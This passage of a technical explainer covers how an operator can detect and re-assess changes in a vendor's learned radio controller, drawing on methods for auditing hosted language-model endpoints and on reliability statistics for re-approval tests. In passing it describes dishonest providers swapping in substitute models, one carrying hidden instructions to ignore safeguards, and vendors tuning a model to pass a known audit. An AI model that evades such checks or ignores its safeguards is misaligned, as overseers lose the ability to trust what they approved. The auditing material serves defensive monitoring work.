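The choice of readings matters more. Suppose an update altered the answers to 1% of heavy-load readings. A stored set of 100 such readings would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing the change entirely. Heavy load made up only 5% of the approval episodes, so a random sample from the logs would contain few heavy-load readings. These matter most here, so the engineers should deliberately include more of them.

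A random policy can return two different tilts for the same reading without having changed, so the engineers have to compare distributions of answers, ideally with dozens of stored answers per reading. The operator in the example logged only one answer per reading, because each reading occurred once in live operation, but the engineers can still use a *swap test*. If nothing has changed, the old and new answers to a reading are interchangeable. The engineers compute the average difference between new and old answers, then recompute it thousands of times, each time tossing a coin for every reading to decide whether to swap its two answers. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the recomputed ones, the policy has changed.

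Comparing averages will not detect a controller that keeps the same average tilt but swings more widely around it. *Kernel conditional tests from learning-theoretic bounds* (2025) shows how to extend a test of averages at a given input to variances or whole distributions. For the variance, the test compares the averages of both the action and its square, because two distributions that match on both have the same variance.

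The controller also sets many antennas at once, and a separate test for each setting would soon raise a false alarm. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) deals with the same problem in comparing many features of text from language models. One remedy it uses is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 settings and an overall level of 5%, each setting is tested at 0.25%. The paper also uses Fisher's method to combine several results into one, but this requires independent tests, and the settings of neighbouring antennas are rarely independent.

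Memory complicates the replay further. The output of a policy with memory depends on earlier readings as well as the current one, so the engineers have to replay whole episodes in order, starting from the same initial memory. If the policy's memory includes its own past actions, they also have to supply the recorded action at each step, because otherwise one different action would alter the inputs to later steps. The vendor has to provide a separate session that the engineers can reset. Sending old readings into the live session could disturb the memory of the controller that is running the network.

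Some services may accept only live readings. The operator then has to compare old logs with new ones, and since heavy load is more common in the new ones, a plain comparison of settings would mostly reflect the load. *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (2026) presents a test for data of this type:

1. Compute a statistic S that measures how differently the two logs link readings to actions.
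2. Pool the records and deal them into two artificial logs of the original sizes. A record's chance of landing in the "old" log depends on how likely its reading was to come from the old log.
3. Compute the statistic again for the artificial logs, and repeat B times.
4. Calculate p = (1 + the number of artificial statistics that are at least S) / (1 + B).

The artificial logs differ in load much as the real ones do, but their actions come from one shared pool, so a small p-value suggests that the policy's responses have changed. The test has little data to use where the old log contains few comparable readings, as the operator's does under heavy load.

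Standard two-sample tests also need independent observations, which logs don't provide because each state of a dynamical system depends on earlier ones. *A Kernel Two-sample Test for Dynamical Systems* (Solowjow, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by estimating from the data how quickly the dependence fades and building the result into the test. More crudely, the radio operator could keep only records that are far apart in time. Replaying fixed readings through a memoryless policy avoids the problem because the policy then draws each answer independently.

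### Detecting changes in hosted language models

Users of hosted language models have the same problem, which researchers have studied more closely in language models than in controllers. A provider serves a model at an address called an *endpoint*. The model writes text in small units called *tokens*, and before writing each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare an endpoint with a trusted copy of the model on the auditor's own machine. For each of 100 ordinary prompts, the auditor collects one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the copy, then scores every answer by how unexpected its words are to the copy. If the two models are the same, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the copy's answers, so the 100 ranks should be evenly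 spread. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]², summed over i = 1, …, n

where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank on a scale from 0 to 1.

Zhu and colleagues imagined a dishonest provider that sends only some requests to a substitute model. They averaged the test's detection rate over every possible share of substituted requests, giving a score between 0 and 1. The test scored 0.86 to 0.90 when the substitute had hidden instructions to ignore its safeguards. When the substitute was a 4-bit quantized version, the test scored 0.39 to 0.64 on ordinary conversation. It mostly missed 8-bit quantization, scoring 0.05 to 0.13.

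Replaying readings can produce a false alarm when only their format has changed. A rival test that compares text character by character flagged one provider in every trial because the provider's answers lacked a leading space. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the detection rate fell to 0.21. A radio vendor could cause a similar problem by starting to report tilts in different units.

*Log-probability tracking* needs no trusted copy. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the logarithms of the highest token probabilities. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the server processes requests in batches with other users' traffic. The method therefore averages each token's log-probability over several requests at two different times. Its statistic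 is

S = (1/m) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|, summed over i = 1, …, m

where m is the number of tokens observed, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i. To judge whether S is large, the method pools all the replies, splits them at random many times and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large.

The researchers tested this on 58 altered versions of each of five open models, with 10 replies on each side of every comparison. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

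| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Repeating 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing longer answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the top two methods overlap, so log-probability tracking's clearer advantage is its lower cost. It also detected changes as small as a single fine-tuning step, which adjusts the weights once based on one example. All the methods were worse at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less. The main practical limit is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

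*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model using only the tokens it returns. A setting called temperature controls the randomness of the output, and at its lowest value the model picks the most probable token. For most prompts, a small change in the weights doesn't change which token is most probable. But for a few prompts, called *border inputs*, two tokens tie for most probable, and the model returns sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights can break this tie.

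The supporting theory covers any small change in the weights. Write h for the direction of the change, J for how strongly the token probabilities respond to the weights, and F for the covariance of the sampled tokens. The ease of detection depends on a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR² = hᵀJᵀF⁻¹Jh

As the temperature approaches zero, this ratio falls to zero if a single token is the most likely, but if two or more tie for most likely, it grows without limit for almost every direction h.

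The resulting method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. It then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check takes three answers per input. If two answers are equally likely, all three samples will match a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed. One border input would therefore often give a false alarm, so the method averages the differences from the reference across all five.

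Hourly checks with B3IT cost about $2.20 a year at the prices used and had an AUC of 0.90. The next-best black-box method cost $67 a year to reach 0.88, and had an AUC of only 0.61 at B3IT's price. When the monitored model had changed by a single fine-tuning step, B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs for 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they surveyed.

Border inputs are specific to one model, so a change can make them useless for later checks. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses the same fixed prompts for every endpoint and adds up evidence over time using *e-values*, measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed. E-values let the assessor stop at any time without invalidating the result. Fixed prompts may be less sensitive than tuned probes, but the reference remains usable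 after an update.

### What carries over to a controller

All of these methods were developed and tested on language models, so their error rates for controllers with continuous settings are unknown. The fixed prompt set carries over most easily, since it does the same job as the stored readings.

A controller may be easier to test than a language model because it returns its settings, such as tilt angles and power levels, as numbers, while a chat user sees only words. If the policy has no randomness and the service returns all the decimals, almost any change in the weights should alter a few of those decimals. Log-probability tracking uses similar information, and its permutation test would work on repeated settings with little modification.

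Rounding removes some of that advantage. If the service rounds every tilt to the nearest half degree, a small change in the weights has no visible effect for most readings. Readings whose unrounded tilt is close to a rounding boundary are the exception, and could serve as border inputs. An engineer could look for them by changing a reading gradually until the returned tilt jumps. Border inputs should work better for choices between separate options, such as which cell a phone should join, because these have real ties.

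When the controller's answers are random, a change is easier to detect if it is large relative to their usual spread. With plenty of old answers for comparison, a shift of δ moves the average of n new answers by about δ√n/σ standard errors, where σ is the standard deviation of individual answers. A shift of 0.1 degrees needs about 100 queries to reach two standard errors if σ is 0.5 degrees, but only about four if σ is 0.1 degrees. The engineers should therefore include readings for which the policy's answers have always varied little.

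The rank-based test also looks usable if stored answers replace the trusted copy of the vendor's controller, which the operator can't run. The operator could have stored 100 answers per reading at approval and ranked today's answer among them. It would have to test one setting at a time or combine several into one score, and the test's power would depend on that choice.

A test that can detect a single fine-tuning step will probably also detect many harmless changes. The engineers should therefore check how large the differences are and which readings they occur on. Small differences at each step can still build up over an episode, so the engineers can't rule out harm without running whole episodes.

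### Changes behind the same version name

Asking the vendor which version is running would be much easier, but a version name may refer to more than one system. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) found this for hosted language models in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. Over two months, they sent OpenAI the same prompt with the same settings under six model names and collected 69,600 values of a field that OpenAI describes as identifying the backend configuration. They received between 37 and 223 different values for each name. The dated versions, which users expect to stay fixed, had between 37 and 163, and no single value accounted for more than 18.8% of the replies under any name.

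This doesn't prove that OpenAI had dozens of differently behaving models behind each name. The company has not published exactly what the field means and has since deprecated it, and some of the variation may come from hardware that has little effect on the answers. An assessor who treated every new value as a new policy would have to re-approve the system constantly, but ignoring all of them could mean missing a real update.

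Other monitoring has found stronger evidence of real changes. Log-probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints in more than four months, although Chauvin and colleagues could not tell whether the model or the infrastructure had changed. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two said they couldn't share details and two didn't answer. Monitoring 53 endpoints with B3IT for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog supports one of them. The company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another with a different design and twice as many weights.

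Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim *unbound* when nobody can later recover the system it applied to. An approval of "version 3" of a radio controller would be unbound if the vendor could change the software behind that name. They suggest two ways to restore the link between a claim and its system. In *cryptographic attestation*, protected hardware signs each answer together with proof of the software that produced it, so any change to that software is visible. This needs the vendor's cooperation and a lot of engineering. An external behavioural test can be run without the vendor's cooperation, but it can only show that the system is probably the same. The operator should keep the replay set secret and make it look like normal traffic, so that the vendor can't tune a new model to pass the test.

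A radio operator has a simpler option if the vendor delivers the policy as a sealed program. The operator can compute a cryptographic hash of the file (a short code that changes if any part of the file changes) at approval and again after drift is flagged. Matching hashes show that the file is the same, without revealing its contents. This check does not cover configuration stored elsewhere or anything the program learns after installation.

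### How much the load explains

While the replay runs, the engineers can split the recorded failures by load. The figures are illustrative, as before:

| Load | Approval trials | Flagged window |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 950 (1.05%) | 2 of 140 (1.4%) |
| Heavy | 10 of 50 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| All | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 14 of 200 (7%) |

The failure rate at each load has barely changed, but the overall failure rate has more than tripled. Heavy load rose from 5% of episodes at approval to 30% in the flagged window. With failure rates of about 20% under heavy load and 1% otherwise, that shift raises the expected overall rate from 1.95% to 6.7%, so it could account for nearly the whole rise without any change in the policy.

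Econometricians have long used this kind of calculation, called Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, as *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) notes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) adapts it to machine learning by comparing the old and new error rates on the same mix of inputs, which removes the effect of any change in the mix. For the radio controller, replacing the old approval rates with the recent ones adds less than 0.4 percentage points when heavy load makes up between 5% and 30% of the mix.

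Calculating the effect of a shift matters because a visible shift isn't necessarily the cause of a decline. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) notes that many shifts have no effect on performance, that some improve it, and that the cause of a decline may be a variable the model never receives. For example, if the crowds had arrived with a new type of phone, the load readings alone would not reveal the change in phones.

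The matching 20% failure rates are weaker evidence for the load explanation than they seem. Ten failures in 50 episodes give an exact 90% interval of 11.3% to 31.6% for the heavy-load failure rate at approval. When heavy load made up 5% of episodes, this uncertainty hardly mattered, because the overall failure rate was between 1.5% and 2.5% across the interval. At 30% heavy load, the same interval gives an overall rate of 4.1% to 10.2%. The original controller would have met the 5% limit under the new load only if its heavy-load failure rate was at most about 14.3%, and the approval trials can't show whether it was.

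The matching rates also don't show that the policy is unchanged. With 50 and 60 episodes, the difference between the two heavy-load rates has a standard error of about 7.7 percentage points, so the true rate could have risen or fallen by about 13 points within a 90% interval. That interval is too narrow if the heavy-load episodes came from only one or two crowded evenings, because episodes from the same evening tend to succeed or fail together. The failure rate under ordinary load could also have changed, since two failures in 140 episodes are consistent with rates from about 0.3% to 4.4%.

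Episodes labeled "heavy load" can also differ in how heavy the load was. If the recent episodes were far above the threshold and the approval episodes just above it, a matching failure rate would mean that the controller had improved or been lucky. Narrower load bands would help, but they would leave even fewer episodes in each. The engineers should also classify each episode by the total demand across the area before the episode begins, because load measured later partly reflects the controller's actions.

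### Running the old and new policies side by side

If the vendor can still supply the approved version, the operator can separate the policy from the conditions by experiment. It runs the old and new policies under both the old and the new conditions, which makes four combinations. The approval trials cover the old policy under the old conditions, with a 2% failure rate, and the flagged window covers the current policy under the new conditions, with 7%. The other two combinations are the informative ones:

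| Old policy, new conditions | Current policy, old conditions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 7% | About 2% | The conditions caused the rise |
| About 2% | About 7% | The policy caused the rise |
| About 2% | About 2% | The current policy fails only under the new conditions |
| About 7% | About 7% | Either change is enough to cause the rise |

The case where both are about 2% is easy to miss without the experiment. An update might save energy at ordinary load but leave too little spare capacity for a crowd. Neither testing the update in quiet conditions nor checking the old version would reveal the fault.

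The operator should run the two policies over the same weeks, because comparing this month's trials with last year's would confuse the effect of the policy with the effects of everything else that has changed. It can choose a policy at random for each block of time. Behdin and colleagues report that Lyft extensively used *switchback experiments*, which alternate between systems in this way, before it released its learning dispatcher worldwide. The blocks need to be long enough for the effects of the previous policy to fade, since each policy starts with the load the other left. Discarding the first episode or two of each block would help.

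Running both versions to compare them under heavy load is slow. Suppose they fail in 20% and 30% of heavy-load episodes. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the operator needs about 230 heavy-load episodes per version, which takes about 15 days if the two versions share 30 such episodes a day. The replay should come first because it may settle the matter within hours. If the replayed answers match closely over a wide range of readings, running both versions would probably waste two weeks.

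Sometimes engineers can't test both the old and new versions under both old and new conditions. The vendor may have deleted the old version, or a new tower block may have changed the conditions so that the old ones exist only in a simulator. The fallback controller offers a partial substitute for this comparison because the operator owns it and knows that its rules haven't changed. If it now fails more often than it used to at the same load, the network has probably become harder to control, whether or not the policy has also changed. If its failure rate is the same as before, the policy becomes the more likely cause, although the problem could still be a faulty sensor that the policy relies on and the fallback ignores. The engineers can check for that by comparing the sensor's reading with an independent measurement of the same load.

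## Setting the pass mark and the number of trials

The logs point to heavier load as the main reason for the extra failures, but the operator can't tell from them how often the controller fails now. The approval trials took place before the change, and the flagged window probably overstates the failure rate because the monitor selected it for its failures. The operator needs to run new episodes, and should set the pass mark and the number of episodes before the first one starts. Anyone who picks the pass mark after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the controller meets.

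### Three claims that sound alike

An engineer who reports that the controller is "still fine" might mean that its failure probability is within the 5% limit, that it is no worse than at approval by more than some margin, or that it hasn't changed at all. The same data can support one of these claims and count against another. As an illustration, take a margin of three percentage points and compare two possible sets of fresh trials with the 20 failures in 1,000 episodes at approval, using 95% confidence throughout:

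| Claim | 4 failures in 100 fresh episodes | 36 failures in 1,000 fresh episodes |
|---|---|---|
| The failure probability is at most 5% | Not shown (upper bound 8.9%) | Shown (upper bound 4.7%) |
| It has risen by at most 3 points since approval | Not shown (the rise could be 5.3 points) | Shown (the rise is at most 2.8 points) |
| It is unchanged | Not contradicted | Contradicted |

The two sets have similar failure rates, 4% and 3.6%, yet every verdict is reversed. A test of "unchanged" assumes no change unless the data contradict it, and 100 episodes rarely contain enough failures to do so. If an operator approved controllers whenever this test found no change, running fewer episodes would make approval more likely. The test suits a monitor, which should raise an alarm only when there is evidence of change, but approval should require evidence in the controller's favour.

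The choice between the other two claims depends on where the limit came from. If the network can tolerate a failure rate of at most 5%, the controller should meet that limit regardless of its earlier failure rate. A "no worse" claim makes more sense when people trust the old system but nobody set an absolute limit. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives two regulatory examples. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route for a medical device that is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and French railway law requires that safety after a change be at least equivalent to what it was before.

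With a margin of two points instead of three, the controller with 36 failures in 1,000 trials would fail the "no worse" test while still meeting the 5% limit. If each re-assessment compares the controller only with the previous re-assessment, a controller approved at a 2% failure rate could reach 4%, then 6%, then 8%, and stay within a two-point margin each time. Comparing it with the original approval every time prevents this.

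For the radio controller, the simplest course is to keep the rule the operator used at approval, that the 95% upper confidence bound must be no higher than 5%. The operator must also state which conditions the claim covers. If heavy load now makes up 30% of episodes, it must also make up 30% of the fresh trials, or the result will not reflect the network's current conditions.

### How many episodes

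The shortest possible test allows no failures. If the failure probability is p, then n independent episodes all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The operator wants a controller that is at the limit, or worse, to produce such a clean run with a probability of at most δ, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the zero-failure rule:

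n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p)

| Acceptance limit | Clean episodes needed | Time at 100 episodes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | Under a day |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 300 days |

A useful shortcut is that the number is roughly 3/p.

The test needs only 59 episodes, but it often rejects good controllers. A controller that still fails only 2% of the time, as it did when the operator first approved it, has a 0.98⁵⁹, or about 30%, chance of completing all 59 without a failure. The operator would therefore reject it about 70% of the time.

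A longer test can allow some failures. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which the operator used at approval, handles any number of them. For k failures in n episodes, the bound U is the solution of

Σ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i = 0, …, k

U is the failure probability at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. When k = 0, the equation reduces to (1 − U)ⁿ = δ, which is the zero-failure rule. GS and colleagues chose this bound over the more familiar normal approximation because the approximation is unreliable when failures are rare. After a run with no failures, it gives an upper bound of zero, even if the run lasted only three episodes.

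The chance that a good controller passes is the *power* of the test. For a 5% limit and a true failure rate of 2%, it rises slowly with the length of the test:

| Episodes | Most failures that still pass | Chance that a 2% controller passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% |
| 234 | 6 | 81% |
| 260 | 7 | 85% |

Statisticians often aim for 80% power, which here takes 234 episodes, or a little over two days. Running 250 episodes would lower the power to 76%, because the rule doesn't allow a seventh failure until episode 260 and the 16 extra episodes only give the controller more chances to fail. It is better to pick a length at which the number of allowed failures has just gone up.

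The number of episodes needed depends far more on the gap between the true failure rate and the limit than on anything else. At a true rate of 1%, a test of 124 episodes that allows at most two failures has 87% power. For 80% power, the operator needs about 600 episodes at a true rate of 3% and about 2,700, or 27 days of operation, at 4%. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of episodes. If the controller is just inside its limit, conditions may change again before the test ends.

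The logged failure rates suggest a worse controller, one that fails about 6.7% of the time under the new mix of load. Such a controller would have less than a 1% chance of passing the 234-episode test. Failing would not prove that the controller exceeds the limit (a test with 80% power to show that would need about 1,100 episodes), but the operator's rule doesn't require such proof. The controller is more likely to pass a test on ordinary load alone, where the records suggest a failure rate of about 1%. That test needs 124 episodes, which would take about two days at 70 ordinary-load episodes a day. A pass would support approval for ordinary load only.

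All these figures assume independent episodes. GS and colleagues arrange this by resetting their simulator to a fresh random state before each episode, which nobody can do with a live network. To allow for episodes from the same day succeeding or failing together, a standard correction divides the number of episodes by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of episodes in each day and ρ is the correlation between two episodes on the same day. With 100 episodes a day and a correlation of just 0.02, the divisor is about 3, so 234 episodes are worth about 79. The operator would gain more by spreading the same number over several weeks than by running them back to back. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, take another way out. They derive bounds for failure-free tests that include the assessor's doubts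 about independence, so the assessor no longer has to assume it.

### Looking at the results early

People watch trials as they run, and a fixed-length test doesn't account for decisions to extend it based on the results. Suppose the operator plans to pass the controller if it completes 59 episodes without a failure, sees one failure, and runs 34 more because one failure in 93 would also have been a pass. Each rule alone passes a controller with a failure rate at the 5% limit no more than 5% of the time. Used one after the other, they pass it 7.5% of the time. If the operator extends the test again, to allow two failures in 124 episodes, the figure rises to 9.3%.

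Robotics researchers have the same difficulty. Trials on a real robot take time and labour, so researchers often run only 10 to 60 of them. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) treat extending a failed test as a form of p-hacking, which means reworking an analysis until it gives the desired result. Their alternative, STEP, compares a new policy with a baseline on successes and failures. The evaluator fixes the error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, the running totals determine whether the test declares one policy better or continues with another pair. STEP spreads the permitted 5% chance of error across all the possible stopping points, so early checks use only part of it. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests, and it works for any policy with pass-or-fail outcomes,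 including those trained by reinforcement learning.

A pass-or-fail verdict ignores how close a failed episode came to success. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use graded progress instead, so that a robot which completes 90% of a task scores 0.9 and one that never moves scores 0. Their test, N-SCORE, keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it updates the measure by

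Xₙ = Xₙ₋₁ × [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)]

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new policy and the baseline, and ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly one pair can move the measure. The mathematics is that of a fair bet. If the new policy is no better, the multiplier averages at most 1, and a quantity of this kind has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every trial and stop once X reaches 20. On data from more than 4,500 robot trials and 2,000 simulated ones, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-length tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that use only success and failure. Both figures are best cases.

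*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several policies at once. Ranking three policies requires three pairwise comparisons, and ranking four requires six. AnyRank gives each comparison a share of the total error budget and, once it settles one, reassigns that share to the comparisons still open. It also directs new trials to the policies where they should help most, and it can use a ranking predicted in simulation to reduce the number of trials. A bad prediction means more trials but doesn't raise the error rate. AnyRank reportedly needs up to 50% fewer robot trials than other rigorous methods.

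All three methods compare policies with one another, but the operator has to compare one policy with a fixed limit. The best of three controllers may still fail 8% of the time. The methods could help the operator choose between the current version, the approved version and the fallback controller, but the chosen controller would still have to meet the limit.

Testing a controller against a fixed limit takes fewer episodes than comparing it with another controller, because the limit has no sampling error. To show that a controller with a true failure rate of 2% beats one with a true rate of 5%, the operator would need roughly 460 episodes with each. To show that it beats a fixed limit of 5%, the operator needs 234 episodes in total.

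The betting rule adapts easily. Let f be 1 if an episode fails and 0 if it succeeds, and use

Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ × [1 + ξ(0.05 − f)]

If the true failure probability is 5% or more, the multiplier again averages at most 1, so the operator can approve the controller when W reaches 20. For a controller that fails 2% of the time, the best value of ξ is about 0.63. Each success then multiplies W by 1.03, and each failure multiplies it by 0.4. A run with no failures passes after 97 episodes, and each failure adds about 30 episodes.

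Being able to check the results at any time requires more episodes. A clean run has to last 97 episodes instead of 59, and a controller that fails 2% of the time needs about 250 on average, slightly more than the 234 of the fixed test. However, the fixed test fails to approve such a controller 19% of the time, while this test can continue until there is enough evidence. The operator can also stop testing a controller that seems unlikely to pass at any point without raising the risk of a wrong approval. The main difficulty is choosing ξ. If the true failure rate is 4%, a value of 0.63 makes W lose more on failures than it gains on successes, and W will usually never reach 20. N-SCORE deals with this by adjusting ξ during testing, using only the results of earlier trials, and the same method works here.

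The 70% saving is much less certain to carry over. Graded scores measure average progress, but the operator's limit is on the share of episodes that fail. A controller could carry more traffic on average and still break the interference limit more often. To benefit from graded scores, the operator would have to set a separate limit, such as one on the average safety cost, and accept that it provides a different guarantee.

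### Several attempts at the same test

If the controller fails, the vendor will probably retrain it and ask for another test. A controller with a 5% failure probability has a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-episode test once, and a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The chance is also 39% that at least one of ten retrained controllers passes if each still has a 5% failure probability, so calling each one a new version doesn't remove the problem.

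The remedy is to treat the 5% as a budget for the whole series of attempts that follows one flag. If the operator expects at most five attempts, it can allow 1% for each. If it can't tell how many there will be, it can halve the allowance each time, to 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, since these never add up to more than 5%. This is surprisingly cheap. The zero-failure test grows from 59 episodes to 72 for the first attempt, 86 for the second and 99 for the third, so each further attempt costs about 14 more clean episodes. (A good controller also becomes less likely to pass, which is another reason to use a longer test that allows some failures.)

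Testing one controller under many conditions uses up the error budget in the same way. GS and colleagues tested a policy that drove a simulated car under nine combinations of sensor and control noise. They wanted 90% confidence in all nine verdicts together, so they gave each combination a ninth of the 10% error budget. With no noise, the policy failed 4.6% of 10,000 episodes. The upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%, just over their 5% limit, so it did not pass. If they had tested only that condition, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed.

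An even split is often wasteful. The operator could instead test the controller under ordinary load first and go on to heavy load only if it passes, using the full 5% for each test. The chance of any wrong approval stays at or below 5%, because a controller that is bad under ordinary load has to pass the first test before the second can lead to another wrong approval. The operator has to fix the order in advance. AnyRank offers this arrangement as a setting.

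The vendor may also test twenty retrained versions privately and submit the best. That does no harm if the vendor uses its own data and the operator then tests the submitted version on fresh episodes. If the vendor has already seen the operator's test episodes, it may have picked the version that scored best on those episodes by chance.

Starting a new budget for wrong approvals with each flag seems reasonable, because the system or its surroundings have changed. But an operator that gets four flags a year, and allows a 5% chance of wrong approval each time, could approve a bad controller about once every five years if all the candidates were bad. Where one wrong approval would have very serious consequences, 5% is too high.

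### Whether the old record still counts

The stricter the limit, the more it matters whether the operator has to start again or can use the 1,000 approval episodes already on file. At a 0.01% limit, the operator would need 300 days without a failure, and much of the evidence would have to come from simulation.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out how little testing can show at the extreme. Suppose that software has run for a time t₀ without failing and that the assessor began with no opinion about it. They calculate the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing as

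t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is therefore a 50% chance of another 1,000 without one. A common requirement for passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An assessor with no prior opinion would need to see a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, to have a 50% chance of a billion more. An assessor who tests for much less time and still claims such reliability is relying almost entirely on what they believed beforehand.

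Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing gains in reliability. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the test record of a command and control system whose engineers tried to repair it after every failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, because the most frequent faults show up first and later repairs remove rarer ones. A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the repaired software for a long time. This applies to a retrained policy too, because retraining is a very large repair.

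If a vendor points to an unbroken record of successful updates, the operator can use a formula from Littlewood and Strigini to estimate the chance that the next one will succeed. After n successes in n attempts, and with no other knowledge, that chance is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successful updates in a row give 11/12, or about 92%, which is below the 95% that the operator asks for.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, accepts a record of past use only if the system and the conditions of use are identical, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021). The paper argues that this is too strict, because a small change rarely ruins a system and the old record is still relevant, though less so. It is hard to determine how much less relevant the record becomes.

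Littlewood and colleagues offer one answer for a new system that replaces an old one. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability for every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. Few assessors can justify a full prior. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, they state only the few beliefs that they can defend, and the method searches all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one that gives the worst answer. Here there are two beliefs:

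- With probability 1 − α, the old system's failure probability was at most some value q.
- With probability c, the new system is no worse than the old one.

The method makes everything else as bad as it can be. If either belief is wrong, it supposes that the new system fails every time. The two beliefs can both hold with a probability as low as c − α, so before any new tests, the expected failure probability could be as high as

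1 − (c − α)(1 − q)

as long as c is larger than α. If it isn't, the worst case is 100%.

For the radio controller, q could be the 2.9% bound from approval, with α = 5%. (A confidence bound isn't strictly a statement of belief, but assessors often read it as one.) The value of c is the operator's confidence that the present controller, under present conditions, is no worse than the approved one was under the old conditions. The formula that Littlewood and colleagues derive for failure-free tests then gives these worst cases:

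| Confidence that things are no worse (c) | Before new tests | After 59 clean episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17.5% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 56.3% | 3.4% |
| 5% or less | 100% | 100% |

These are expected failure probabilities, so they aren't directly comparable with the operator's upper confidence bound. They do show that a clean run quickly rules out the disastrous cases. However, no number of clean episodes will bring the first two rows below 2.9%, because the assessor has said only that the old rate was at most 2.9% and that the new one is no higher, and a new rate of exactly 2.9% fits both statements. To claim a lower rate, the assessor would need evidence that the old system may have been much better than its bound.

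The alarming figures before testing come from supposing that a system which isn't as good as hoped must fail every time. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop, recommends a backup claim, a weaker bound that would hold even if the main claim were wrong. Suppose that the operator could defend a backup claim of 20% for the radio controller. With c at 90%, the worst case before testing would drop from 17.5% to

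0.85 × 2.9% + 0.15 × 20% ≈ 5.5%

Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the assessor's beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one is too optimistic once clean results come in, even if the new system is certainly no worse. A system with a terrible failure rate would soon fail a test, so clean results lead the assessor to drop that possibility. But if the replacement turned a terrible system into a merely poor one, it might pass the same tests, and the assessor would still need to allow for the poor rate. In one of their examples, the expected failure probability after 10,000 clean trials is 0.0138% with the conservative method and about 0.0083% with the old system's prior.

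Everything therefore depends on c, which drift lowers. The operator has to judge c after the flag, knowing that failures have more than tripled and that heavy load is six times as common. It could hardly justify a value of 50%, let alone 90%. An unannounced update by the vendor would lower c further, and if the policy keeps learning, the operator would have to judge c again after every update. The figures in the last column also require a run with no failures, which a controller with a true failure rate of 6.7% would achieve less than 2% of the time.

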